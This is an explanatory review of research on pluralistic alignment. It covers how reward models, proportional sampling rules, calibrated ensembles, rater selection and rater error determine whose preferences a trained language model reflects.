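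They found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. The Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The last option, "not at all likely," had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

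Researchers can at least detect signs that a reward model is pooling different preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained the model on both kinds of judgment without labeling them, the answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 percent for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone.

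This can alert developers to disagreement, but it doesn't solve the A, B, C problem. The version that fits a mean and a variance to each answer's score predicts a 50-50 split between any two answers with equal means, whatever their variances. The same scores would therefore fit both populations.

### Giving each group part of its share

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and gives that person's favorite answer, which reproduces first-choice shares exactly. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can implement it from pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different first choices can produce the same comparisons.

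Their example shows that the problem isn't limited to ties. In the first population, a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, A, C, and a third C, A, B. In the second, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third C, B, A. Both populations prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C by two to one. But B is the favorite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. C is the favorite of a third in both, yet sampling in proportion to exp(r) would produce it only about 19 percent of the time.

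Asking raters to choose their favorite from all four proposals would avoid the problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a random dictatorship that answers each query by sampling a labeler and following that person's choice. This method needs only the frequency of each label for each query. Pairwise comparisons provide these frequencies when a question has two possible answers, but not for the four proposals.

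Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can guarantee from pairwise data. Suppose there are M possible answers and people split evenly on every pair. Any policy must give at least one answer a probability of 1/M or less. The data are consistent with a population in which half of the people rank that answer first and the other half rank it last. Its supporters' share would be a half, but they would get at most 1/M of the answers, or 2/M of that share.

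The limit on the proportionality a method can guarantee is 100 percent for two answers, so perfect proportionality is possible. It falls to 50 percent for four answers and 2 percent for 100. A method can do much better on a particular dataset, but it can't guarantee that on every dataset. Open-ended questions have an enormous number of possible answers, so a developer would have to group those answers into positions before any useful guarantee was possible.

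Kim and colleagues' own rule uses the fact that people who rank an answer first choose it in every comparison. Its first-choice share therefore can't be larger than its lowest win rate against any other answer. The rule treats this upper bound, u, as an estimate of the group's size and gives each answer the probability

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y′)

where the sum covers all the answers. For the population in the Borda example, the rule gives these results.

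| Proposal | First choice | Lowest win rate | Probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| Education and training | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Basic income | 15% | 15% | 11% |
| Lower taxes | 10% | 45% | 33% |

The upper bounds add up to 135 percent, so every group gets at least 100/135, or 74 percent, of its share. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing people's first choices. The rule still gives lower taxes more than three times its share, because the comparisons are consistent with 45 percent of people ranking it first. Matching the first choices would require changing 23 percent of the answers, compared with 35 percent under sampling in proportion to exp(r). But in the A, B, C example, all three upper bounds are 50 percent, so the rule also gives each answer a third.

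Borda counts are known to be vulnerable to groups that misreport their preferences, and the new rule limits what such groups can gain. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, 45 percent rank them B, A, C, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda count. If B's supporters pretend to rank A last, B wins, and a policy that always gives the top answer switches from A to B. Under the new rule, the same tactic would raise B's probability from 36 to 45 percent, its supporters' share of the population.

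Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from the rankings in each of 50 runs. To measure proportionality, they divided the policy's probability of choosing each film by the share of people who ranked it first. The proportionality score is the lowest of these ratios, so a score of 1 means perfect proportionality. The win rate is how often people preferred the policy's film to one drawn at random from the 20.

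| Method | Proportionality score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximization | 0 | 0.78 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Under the new rule, even the worst-served group got about half of its share, well above 10 percent, the most any method can guarantee for 20 answers. But the win rate fell most of the way toward 0.5, the rate for picking films at random. Some loss is unavoidable, because a policy that serves people with unusual tastes has to recommend films that most people like less.

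Standard training scored zero because the version tested had no KL penalty and always chose one film. The experiment didn't include the simpler remedy of sampling in proportion to exp(r), so it doesn't show whether the new rule is more proportional than that remedy.

The language-model results were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on 10 questions about favorite colors, with 10 possible colors and preferences from 1,000 simulated people. They also trained it on general instructions, for which GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the answers by level of expertise or by style. Here the win rate compares the trained model with the original one.

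| Task | Score, new rule | Score, DPO | Win rate, new rule | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Style | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The trained model scored 0.09 for colors, which makes it less proportional, by this measure, than a random draw from the list of 10. Naming each color equally often would score at least 0.10, because no color can be the favorite of more than 100 percent of people. The gain on expertise was very small. The gain on style was larger, but it reflects GPT-4.1's judgments, not the preferences of real groups. Kim and colleagues say that GPT-4.1's labels added noise, and they describe their findings as initial evidence.

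They also prove that a proportional rule can't always choose the majority winner, the answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer A and 49 percent prefer B. A rule that always chose the majority winner would never choose B, so B's supporters would get none of their share. Any rule that guarantees every group some positive fraction of its share must therefore sometimes choose B, even though most people prefer A.

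This conflict would remain even if developers knew everyone's full ranking, unlike the problem of identifying first choices. Kim and colleagues' method has a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportionality toward the majority winner. In the Borda example, standard reward maximization achieves neither aim, because it always chooses one option, lower taxes, and that option isn't the majority winner.

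### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a weighted set of reward models. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score each answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 80 percent of raters prefer the minimum-wage answer to the basic-income answer, models with 80 percent of the total weight should score the minimum-wage answer higher.

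Developers would train a separate policy on each reward model. To aim for distributional pluralism, the system would answer the user with a policy drawn according to the weights. Each policy could express a consistent point of view, so the system wouldn't have to average everyone's preferences into one score. Users could also choose a policy, or see answers from all of them.

A calibrated ensemble doesn't necessarily contain the points of view that people hold. In the first example, an ensemble could give equal weight to two models, one that ranks the answers A, B, C and one that ranks them C, B, A. It would be perfectly calibrated for both populations, but it would never answer B, the favorite of half the people in Population 2. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't reveal how often people would rank an answer first among several.

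The same ambiguity affects combinations of opinions. In the earlier example, the same half of a population supports both a higher minimum wage and a carbon tax. A calibrated ensemble could still contain one model that supports only the wage increase and another that supports only the tax, even though nobody in the population holds either combination.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is also computationally hard. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This holds even for a single prompt when the developer knows exactly how people split on every pair. A perfect ensemble needs at most M(M − 1)/2 + 1 models for M answers, or seven for four answers, but finding them becomes intractable as M grows.

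Approximate calibration takes far fewer models. Suppose an ensemble consists of k reward models, each matching the preferences of a randomly drawn rater. If a share p of the population prefers one answer to another, the share of models that prefer it has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some ensemble of 25 models has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

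Low average error is useful, but an ensemble can have it and still leave out a small group entirely. A random draw of 25 people has a 60 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. With eight people, there is a 43 percent chance of missing a group that makes up 10 percent.

In practice, nobody can sample raters' complete reward functions, so Halpern and colleagues built their ensembles one model at a time. They trained the first model on the share of raters who preferred each answer, then trained each new model to correct the remaining error. This method requires datasets that keep individual votes, but many record only the majority's choice.

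Eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B were trained for each of four datasets. Three datasets contained human ratings, and the fourth used scores from other models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than the best possible model that always sided with the majority. Adding models beyond about six brought only small improvements. The models in each ensemble also ranked possible answers differently, although their rankings were most alike on the dataset of summaries.

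A model that always sides with the majority is a fairly weak baseline. On a pair where raters split 60 to 40, its squared error is 0.16. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict that split exactly, so it would have no error if its scores were used as probabilities. The results therefore don't show that an ensemble matches raters' choices better than one reward model used this way.

The human datasets also averaged only about four to eight raters per comparison. If 10 percent of people hold a view, there is a 66 percent chance that none of four randomly chosen raters holds it. Many comparisons would then appear unanimous, and the ensemble could learn about the minority only from comparisons that someone in the minority happened to rate.

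Halpern and colleagues worry that an ensemble might include reward models whose views nearly everyone would reject. They define a model's disagreement score as the chance that it disagrees with a random rater about a random pair. They call a model an outlier if its score is more than f times the lowest possible score, plus a small allowance for calibration error. For any f of at least 2, they prove that outliers can make up at most 1/(f − 1) of the ensemble's weight, and that developers can remove them without changing the ensemble's share on any pair by more than that.

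Removing outlier models could remove a minority completely. Suppose 90 percent of people share one set of preferences and 10 percent hold the opposite preference on every pair. A perfectly calibrated ensemble could have one model for each group. The majority's model disagrees with a random rater 10 percent of the time, and the minority's model 90 percent of the time. With f set to 8, the threshold is 80 percent, so the minority's model is removed as an outlier. The ensemble then always predicts the majority's preference, but its average squared error is only 0.01, which is within the theorem's bound of about 0.02.

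The procedure in the proof can also remove models that are not outliers. It ranks the models by how much they disagree with the ensemble and drops those that disagree most, up to 1/(f − 1) of the total weight. When f is 11, no model in this example counts as an outlier, but the procedure would still drop the minority's model.

The disagreement score measures only how unusual a model's preferences are, so it can't distinguish a harmful preference from a harmless one that few people share. A developer may have good reasons to exclude a model that favors dangerous answers. However, pruning is optional, and a developer who wanted to protect minorities could inspect the unusual models before deciding which to remove.

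### Linking and repeating judgments

Some of the missing information is easy to collect. To tell the two populations in the first example apart, a developer needs to know which choices came from the same person. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in Population 1, but prefers C to B in Population 2. An anonymous number for each rater would be enough to link their choices, without names or demographic details.

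Researchers can measure the share of people who rank A first among three answers by asking each person to compare A with both B and C. With M answers, each person has to compare A with all M − 1 others, which soon becomes impractical as M grows. Asking people for their favorite or for a full ranking would be easier. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that comparisons among three answers are necessary to identify hidden types of rater.

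In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that a 50 to 50 split can have three different causes. People may hold lasting and opposite preferences, everyone may be choosing inconsistently, or everyone may have no preference but have to pick an answer anyway. Pooled choices look the same in all three cases. Asking the same person to compare the same pair again provides information that pooled choices do not.

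Repeated judgments from the same person separate lasting disagreement from the other two. For example, an 80 to 20 split could arise because everyone prefers A but makes a mistake one time in five. Two judgments would then differ 32 percent of the time, whether they came from two people or from one. If instead a fifth of the people consistently prefer B, two people will still disagree 32 percent of the time, but one person's two judgments will always agree. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two-person rate and the one-person rate measures lasting disagreement.

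Repeated judgments from the same raters would help a developer choose α in Soft Preference Learning, where a low α exaggerates the majority, correcting mistakes but erasing real minorities. The developer could use a low α on questions where raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, and a high α where individual raters are consistent. The developer would also need to let raters decline to choose to find out how many have no preference, because repeated judgments can't distinguish forced choices from random mistakes.

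Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and it assumes that only a rater's lasting preferences link their two judgments. A rater who remembers the first choice and repeats it would seem to hold a firmer view than they do. Consistency can also come from the way the question is asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a single judgment can't show whether a rater has a real preference or is responding to the timing, wording or order of the answers. Repeating a comparison later, with the answers in a different order, would be a better test than asking the identical question twice.

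Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgments from the same person to improve DPO. They assume that raters belong to a few types and aim for the policy that maximizes the average reward across types, with the usual KL penalty. The pairs let them estimate how much rewards differ between people, which standard learning methods cannot do with anonymous data. They add a correction for this variation to the DPO loss. In a small simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favored a compromise between the types, while the corrected version moved closer to the answers with the highest average reward.

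If every type of rater judges every pair and each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, one can recover the average score difference exactly. Suppose one type scores A three points above B and another, equally common type scores B one point above A, so A leads by one point on average. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices would give A a lead of only 0.45. Dividing the chance that both types choose A by the chance that both choose B instead gives exp(3 − 1). Taking the logarithm and dividing by two, the number of types, gives the correct lead of one point.

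This calculation uses only the comparisons on which both types agree, so here it discards the 71 percent on which they disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly must discard every comparison with a disagreement if it is to find the best policy reliably. The calculation also depends on people sometimes choosing against their own preference, and doing so less often when they feel strongly. If both types always chose what they preferred, they would never agree on this pair, and their choices would not show how strongly they felt.

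In a test with Llama-3-8B, the researchers simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training on the comparisons where all three types agreed raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. For a policy trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. Developers could instead train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which would use all the data but require more training and storage.

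A policy that maximizes average reward can give a minority's favorite answer very rarely, even if the average fully accounts for how strongly the minority's members feel. Proportional sampling would require knowing each group's size and favorite answer, which separate reward models could help supply. Shirali and colleagues call their own policy a functional tool for making decisions and advise against using trained policies to represent people's collective preferences.

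## Who rates the answers and which answers they are shown

Linking and repeating judgments tells developers more about the raters they have already hired, but it can't reveal the views of people who weren't asked or preferences for answers that no rater saw. Both gaps exist before training starts, and a method that trains for diverse answers will reproduce them.

Suppose 15 percent of the public wants answer B to some question and everyone else wants answer A, but B's supporters make up only 3 percent of raters. Raters then choose A in 97 percent of comparisons, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln(97/3), or about 3.48. Sampling in proportion to exp(r), where r is an answer's score, reproduces the 97 to 3 split. The method works as its designers intended, but users see B 3 percent of the time instead of 15 percent.

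Real groups are rarely so united, which makes the effect smaller. The error in B's share equals the error in the group's share of the pool multiplied by the difference between the group's support for B and everyone else's. If 60 percent of the group and 20 percent of other people prefer B, it has the support of 26 percent of the public but 21.2 percent of raters. The gap of 4.8 percentage points is 0.12 (the error in the group's share) × 0.40 (the difference in support). An unbalanced pool therefore causes the largest errors on questions where the underrepresented group differs most from everyone else.

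Developers who know each rater's group can correct the shares by weighting. If a group makes up 15 percent of the public but 3 percent of raters, each of its members would count 15/3 = 5 times, and every other rater 85/97, or about 0.88 times. Weighting can't help a group with no raters. In a pool of 40, like the one used for InstructGPT, 3 percent is about one person, and weighting would treat that person's mistakes and quirks as the views of 15 percent of the public.

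### Who the raters are

Few public preference datasets include enough information about their raters for anyone to calculate such weights. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected more of this information for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who each filled in a survey about themselves and then held about six conversations with a selection of 21 language models. Two conversations could be about anything, two were about the participant's values, and two were about something controversial where the participant lived. Each rating links to the participant's anonymized profile. For the United States and Britain, the researchers recruited samples meant to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The pool as a whole still leans White, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers.

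Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They drew groups of American participants at random, let each group pick its favorite model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men picked worse models for the American sample as a whole than representative groups of 100 did.

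Groups of 100 White participants, however, picked models that suited the whole sample better on average than the representative groups' choices but left non-White participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel and missed this loss. The experiment involved choosing among finished models, so it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in training.

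*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which is larger and has a much smaller share of English. Its raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM and with Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
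|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 | 2,215 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters for distributional pluralism because, with only one rater per prompt, it is impossible to tell how opinion on that prompt divides. Ten raters are better, but they may still include no one from a small minority.

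### Answers that raters never see

Raters usually choose among answers that a language model wrote. If a view appears in a share q of the model's answers, a set of n independent samples contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A model that matched the inequality survey would include lower taxes in 34 percent of its sets of four answers. The collapsed model, which names the minimum wage 99 percent of the time, would include lower taxes in about 1 percent. In the other 99 percent, people who favor lower taxes have to choose a different answer, and the dataset records that answer as their preference.

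Zhang and colleagues measured this problem by comparing people's choices with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B.

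Most of the prompts tested two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. For example, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

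In every country, people's choices centered on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The 21 models' answers to the same prompts in English almost all favored secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people had scores at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The rest fell outside the models' range because they were more traditional or more concerned with security. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward the other side. Changing the temperature did not steadily widen the range of values.

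The 41 percent figure probably overstates the difference in spread. Only about 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, and an average over so few choices varies a good deal by chance. The models' scores are steadier because they average over all the relevant prompts. However, chance can't explain why the models' scores fall to one side of the human average, and this difference keeps raters from seeing some answers.

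Averaged across models, sets of four ordinary samples contained a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and a survival answer 30 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values," those figures rose to 60 and 53 percent, although the request named none of the values. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

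The researchers tested whether better candidate answers lead to better training. They prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts: ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the original answers from 21 models, and contrasting answers from Llama alone. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always prefers one value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained Llama models on GPT-4o's choices and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers from before and after training.

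Models fine-tuned with contrasting candidates expressed the chosen value better than the original models roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. Models fine-tuned with either set of independently sampled candidates did so only about as often as expected by chance. Asking one model for contrasting answers was much more useful than collecting answers from 21 models, because all 21 tended to leave out the same values.

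GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the results, so how it classifies answers as traditional affects the win rates. It agreed with human labels on 86 percent of PRISM comparisons for the secular dimension and 78 percent for self-expression. But the same judge scored all three conditions, so the large difference between them very likely comes from the candidate answers. Every label favored a single value, so the experiment leaves open whether a model that can learn a value shared by all its raters would also learn the right proportions when their values differ.

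Contrasting candidates also depend on what the model treats as a difference in values. Four in ten sets still contained no traditional answer. A view that the model has learned little about, or doesn't classify as a value, will remain missing however varied the other answers are.

### How raters and rating rules change a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings to see whether the models would reflect the groups' differences. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. A model without safety training wrote the answers, all in response to prompts about gender.

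Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating and would look smaller if expressed in points on the five-point scale.

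The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores about 3.5 points lower than training on men's.

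Ali and colleagues describe these differences as improvements, but a higher score means only that a model came closer to the standard of emotional awareness implicit in GPT-4o-mini's scoring, which may match some groups' ideas better than others'. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched human experts' judgments 85 percent of the time. Nobody asked Black or conservative participants whether they preferred the models trained on their own group's ratings, so the experiment shows that the source of the ratings changes a model, but not which groups benefit.

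Decisions about how to record and combine the ratings had larger effects. The table shows how much the models' toxicity scores fell after training on each version of the toxicity data.

| Rating scale | Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Three points | Keep every rating | 0.225 |
| Two points | Keep every rating | 0.198 |
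| Five points | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Five points | Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Five points | Use the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Five points | Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it 22 percent more than the two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the advantage may come from having more data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers, so combining them into one rating per answer shrank the dataset by about two thirds. Requiring unanimity left roughly 260 answers. The two-point version also dropped every neutral rating.

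The conclusion is more convincing because averaging, which also leaves one rating per answer, did almost as well as keeping all the ratings. When one rater in three objects strongly, the average changes but the majority vote does not. If that rater is the person the answer insults, discarding the objection makes the model more toxic. Still, lower toxicity is a safety result, and the study did not measure whether any group's opinions appeared in the models' answers in the right proportion.

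### Choosing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies correct for an unbalanced pool of volunteers through sortition, a lottery with demographic quotas. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used sortition to draw panels of 145 people from 1,394 PRISM raters. They based the quotas on the American adult population and set them for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Of all the lotteries that satisfy these quotas, they used the one that gives the raters least likely to be selected the highest possible chance.

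A "Hard Panel" is one panel drawn from the lottery, and training uses only its members' preferences. A "Soft Panel" keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of selection. Suppose a group makes up 15 percent of the public but only 30 of the 1,000 raters in a pool. A panel of 100 that matches the public would include 15 of the 30, so each has a 50 percent chance of selection, compared with 85/970, or about 9 percent, for everyone else. The Hard Panel would drop the other 15, while the Soft Panel would keep all 30 and count each one 5.7 times as much as a rater from outside the group. Weighting the raters to match the public gives the same ratio, with weights of 5 for the group and 0.88 for everyone else.

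The two schemes aim at the same target on average. Write Lᵢ for the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, qᵢ for that rater's chance of selection, and k for the panel's size. The loss for a Hard Panel is the sum of Lᵢ over its members, divided by k. Since rater i is a member with probability qᵢ, the expected loss over all possible panels is

(1/k) Σ qᵢLᵢ

where the sum covers the whole pool. The selection chances add up to k, so this is exactly the Soft Panel's weighted average.

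Sana and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on each kind of data. They tested the models against 75 principles from an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The table shows how many of the other four models each model beat, on average. "US subset" is PRISM's own representative American sample.

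| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Models beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the model trained on all of PRISM, the Hard Panel model won 61.8 percent of the time and the Soft Panel model won 52.0 percent. The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

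If both schemes have the same expected loss, representativeness alone can't explain why the Hard Panel did so much better than the Soft Panel. The main experiment used only one panel drawn by lottery, so that panel may have been unusually good. Training may also behave differently on a small dataset. All the models received the same number of updates, so training went through the Hard Panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. The researchers reran training on the two smaller datasets with fewer updates, so that those models changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same, with slightly smaller gaps. None of the five models was trained on a panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would have been a useful further check.

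The panel also resembled the American public only in some respects. Of its 145 members, 56 took part in PRISM's American study, because the quotas covered demographic categories but not where people lived. The quotas were set separately for each category, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and of Black members but too few Black women. There were no quotas for political views or income. The principles in the test are rules that a public voted on, so a high score doesn't show that a model's answers reproduce the range of that public's opinions.

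A later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, added another preference dataset and found that the benefit depends on the data. The Hard Panel still gave the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. A Hard Panel gains from sortition only if its members provide enough comparisons to train on, as they evidently did on PRISM with a tenth of the data. Where the excluded raters gave better feedback, losing it could outweigh the benefit of improved balance. The Soft Panel mostly avoids this loss by keeping those raters at a lower weight.

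### Error and opinion in raters' disagreement

Even raters in a well-chosen pool often disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues, about three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed 85 percent of the time. That figure treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings, but agreement was also modest on a stricter measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 among women, men, liberals, conservatives, White participants and Black participants, each taken separately. Much of the disagreement is therefore within demographic groups, so quotas for those groups can't ensure that it is represented.

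Some of the variation in ratings is error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports cases where people contradicted themselves. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a reworded version of the same request. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms.

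Raters may have good reasons for changing a rating. Another PRISM participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, so both ratings may have been reasonable. Consistent raters can also interpret the same question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the remedy is clearer instructions.

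Halpern and colleagues treat the split among raters as information and train their ensembles to reproduce it, whereas majority voting treats the minority's ratings as mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of people prefer B, the rest prefer A, and everyone picks the answer they don't prefer one time in five. B then wins 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26 percent of judgments. A policy that reproduces this split gives B to 26 users in 100, 16 of them only because of raters' mistakes. A policy that follows the majority never gives B, even to the 10 percent who prefer it.

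Removing inconsistent raters can shift the result toward one side. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter wouldn't obviously exclude a particular group, but it would remove many of the more permissive ratings.

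It is hard to tell whether this filtering removes errors or sincere opinions. A rater who gives nearly every prompt the maximum score will look very consistent, while one who tries to separate mild harms from serious ones has more chances to contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* leaves open whether filtering leads to better reward models.

Repeated judgments would also let developers estimate the error rate and correct for it. In the example where B wins 26 percent of judgments, they could subtract the 20 percent error rate and divide by 1 − 2 × 0.20, which gives B's true share of 10 percent. The correction assumes that both groups make mistakes equally often. If B's supporters were wrong 40 percent of the time, perhaps because they were rating in a second language, B would win 24 percent of judgments and the same formula would put its support at 6.7 percent. Developers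 would need to repeat items within each group to notice the difference, which is difficult when a group makes up 3 percent of the pool.

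## Whose preferences should form the target

Even if developers could measure everyone's preferences without error, they would still have to decide whose preferences the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues list this among the limits of distributional pluralism, and they leave open whose preferences a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match.

Suppose country X has 90 million people, 30 percent of whom favor some policy, and country Y has 10 million people, 80 percent of whom favor it. The table shows three ways to combine their views. It assumes that a chatbot's users in each country think like their compatriots. The last column uses the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that favors neither side.

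| Who counts | Weight of country Y | Share in favor | Answers in favor after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person equally | 10% | 35% | 0.2% |
| Each country equally | 50% | 55% | 88% |
| Users, three in four of them from Y | 75% | 67.5% | 99.9% |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row. If w is the weight of country Y, the share in favor is 0.30 + 0.50w, so a developer can justify any target from 30 to 80 percent by choosing the weight. Under standard training, that choice also decides which side almost disappears from the model's answers. Proportional sampling makes a poor choice of population less damaging, because the minority side gets at least 32.5 percent of the answers in this example.

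Weighting countries equally also makes the target depend on borders. If Y split into two countries with the same opinions, the average of the three countries would rise from 55 to 63 percent. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about groups of any kind, noting that dividing one perspective into two can increase its influence even if no one's opinion changes.

### Stating the objective and the people separately

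Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim about pluralism has to specify both what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments define success. They classify the model's behavior using the familiar division into Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. They group the people whose judgments count into aggregate populations, countries and regions, and subgroups defined by traits such as age or religion. The same national survey can supply an aggregate target or, if researchers break the results down by age, several subgroup targets.

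The review covers 70 works available by October 2026. Only 29 met its requirements for specifying both an objective and a group of real people. The table shows how often those works addressed each combination, and some works appear in more than one cell.

| Objective | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
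| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Most work on distributional pluralism compares countries or groups within them. Even an aggregate population may be a sample of just one country's residents. The research therefore offers methods for matching a model's answers to a population already chosen, but little guidance on choosing one for a chatbot that people use worldwide.

A model can also match a combined population while misrepresenting each group within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80 percent of the time, and another group of equal size chooses it 20 percent of the time. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall split of 50 to 50, but 60 percent of its answers for each group would have to change to match that group's choices.

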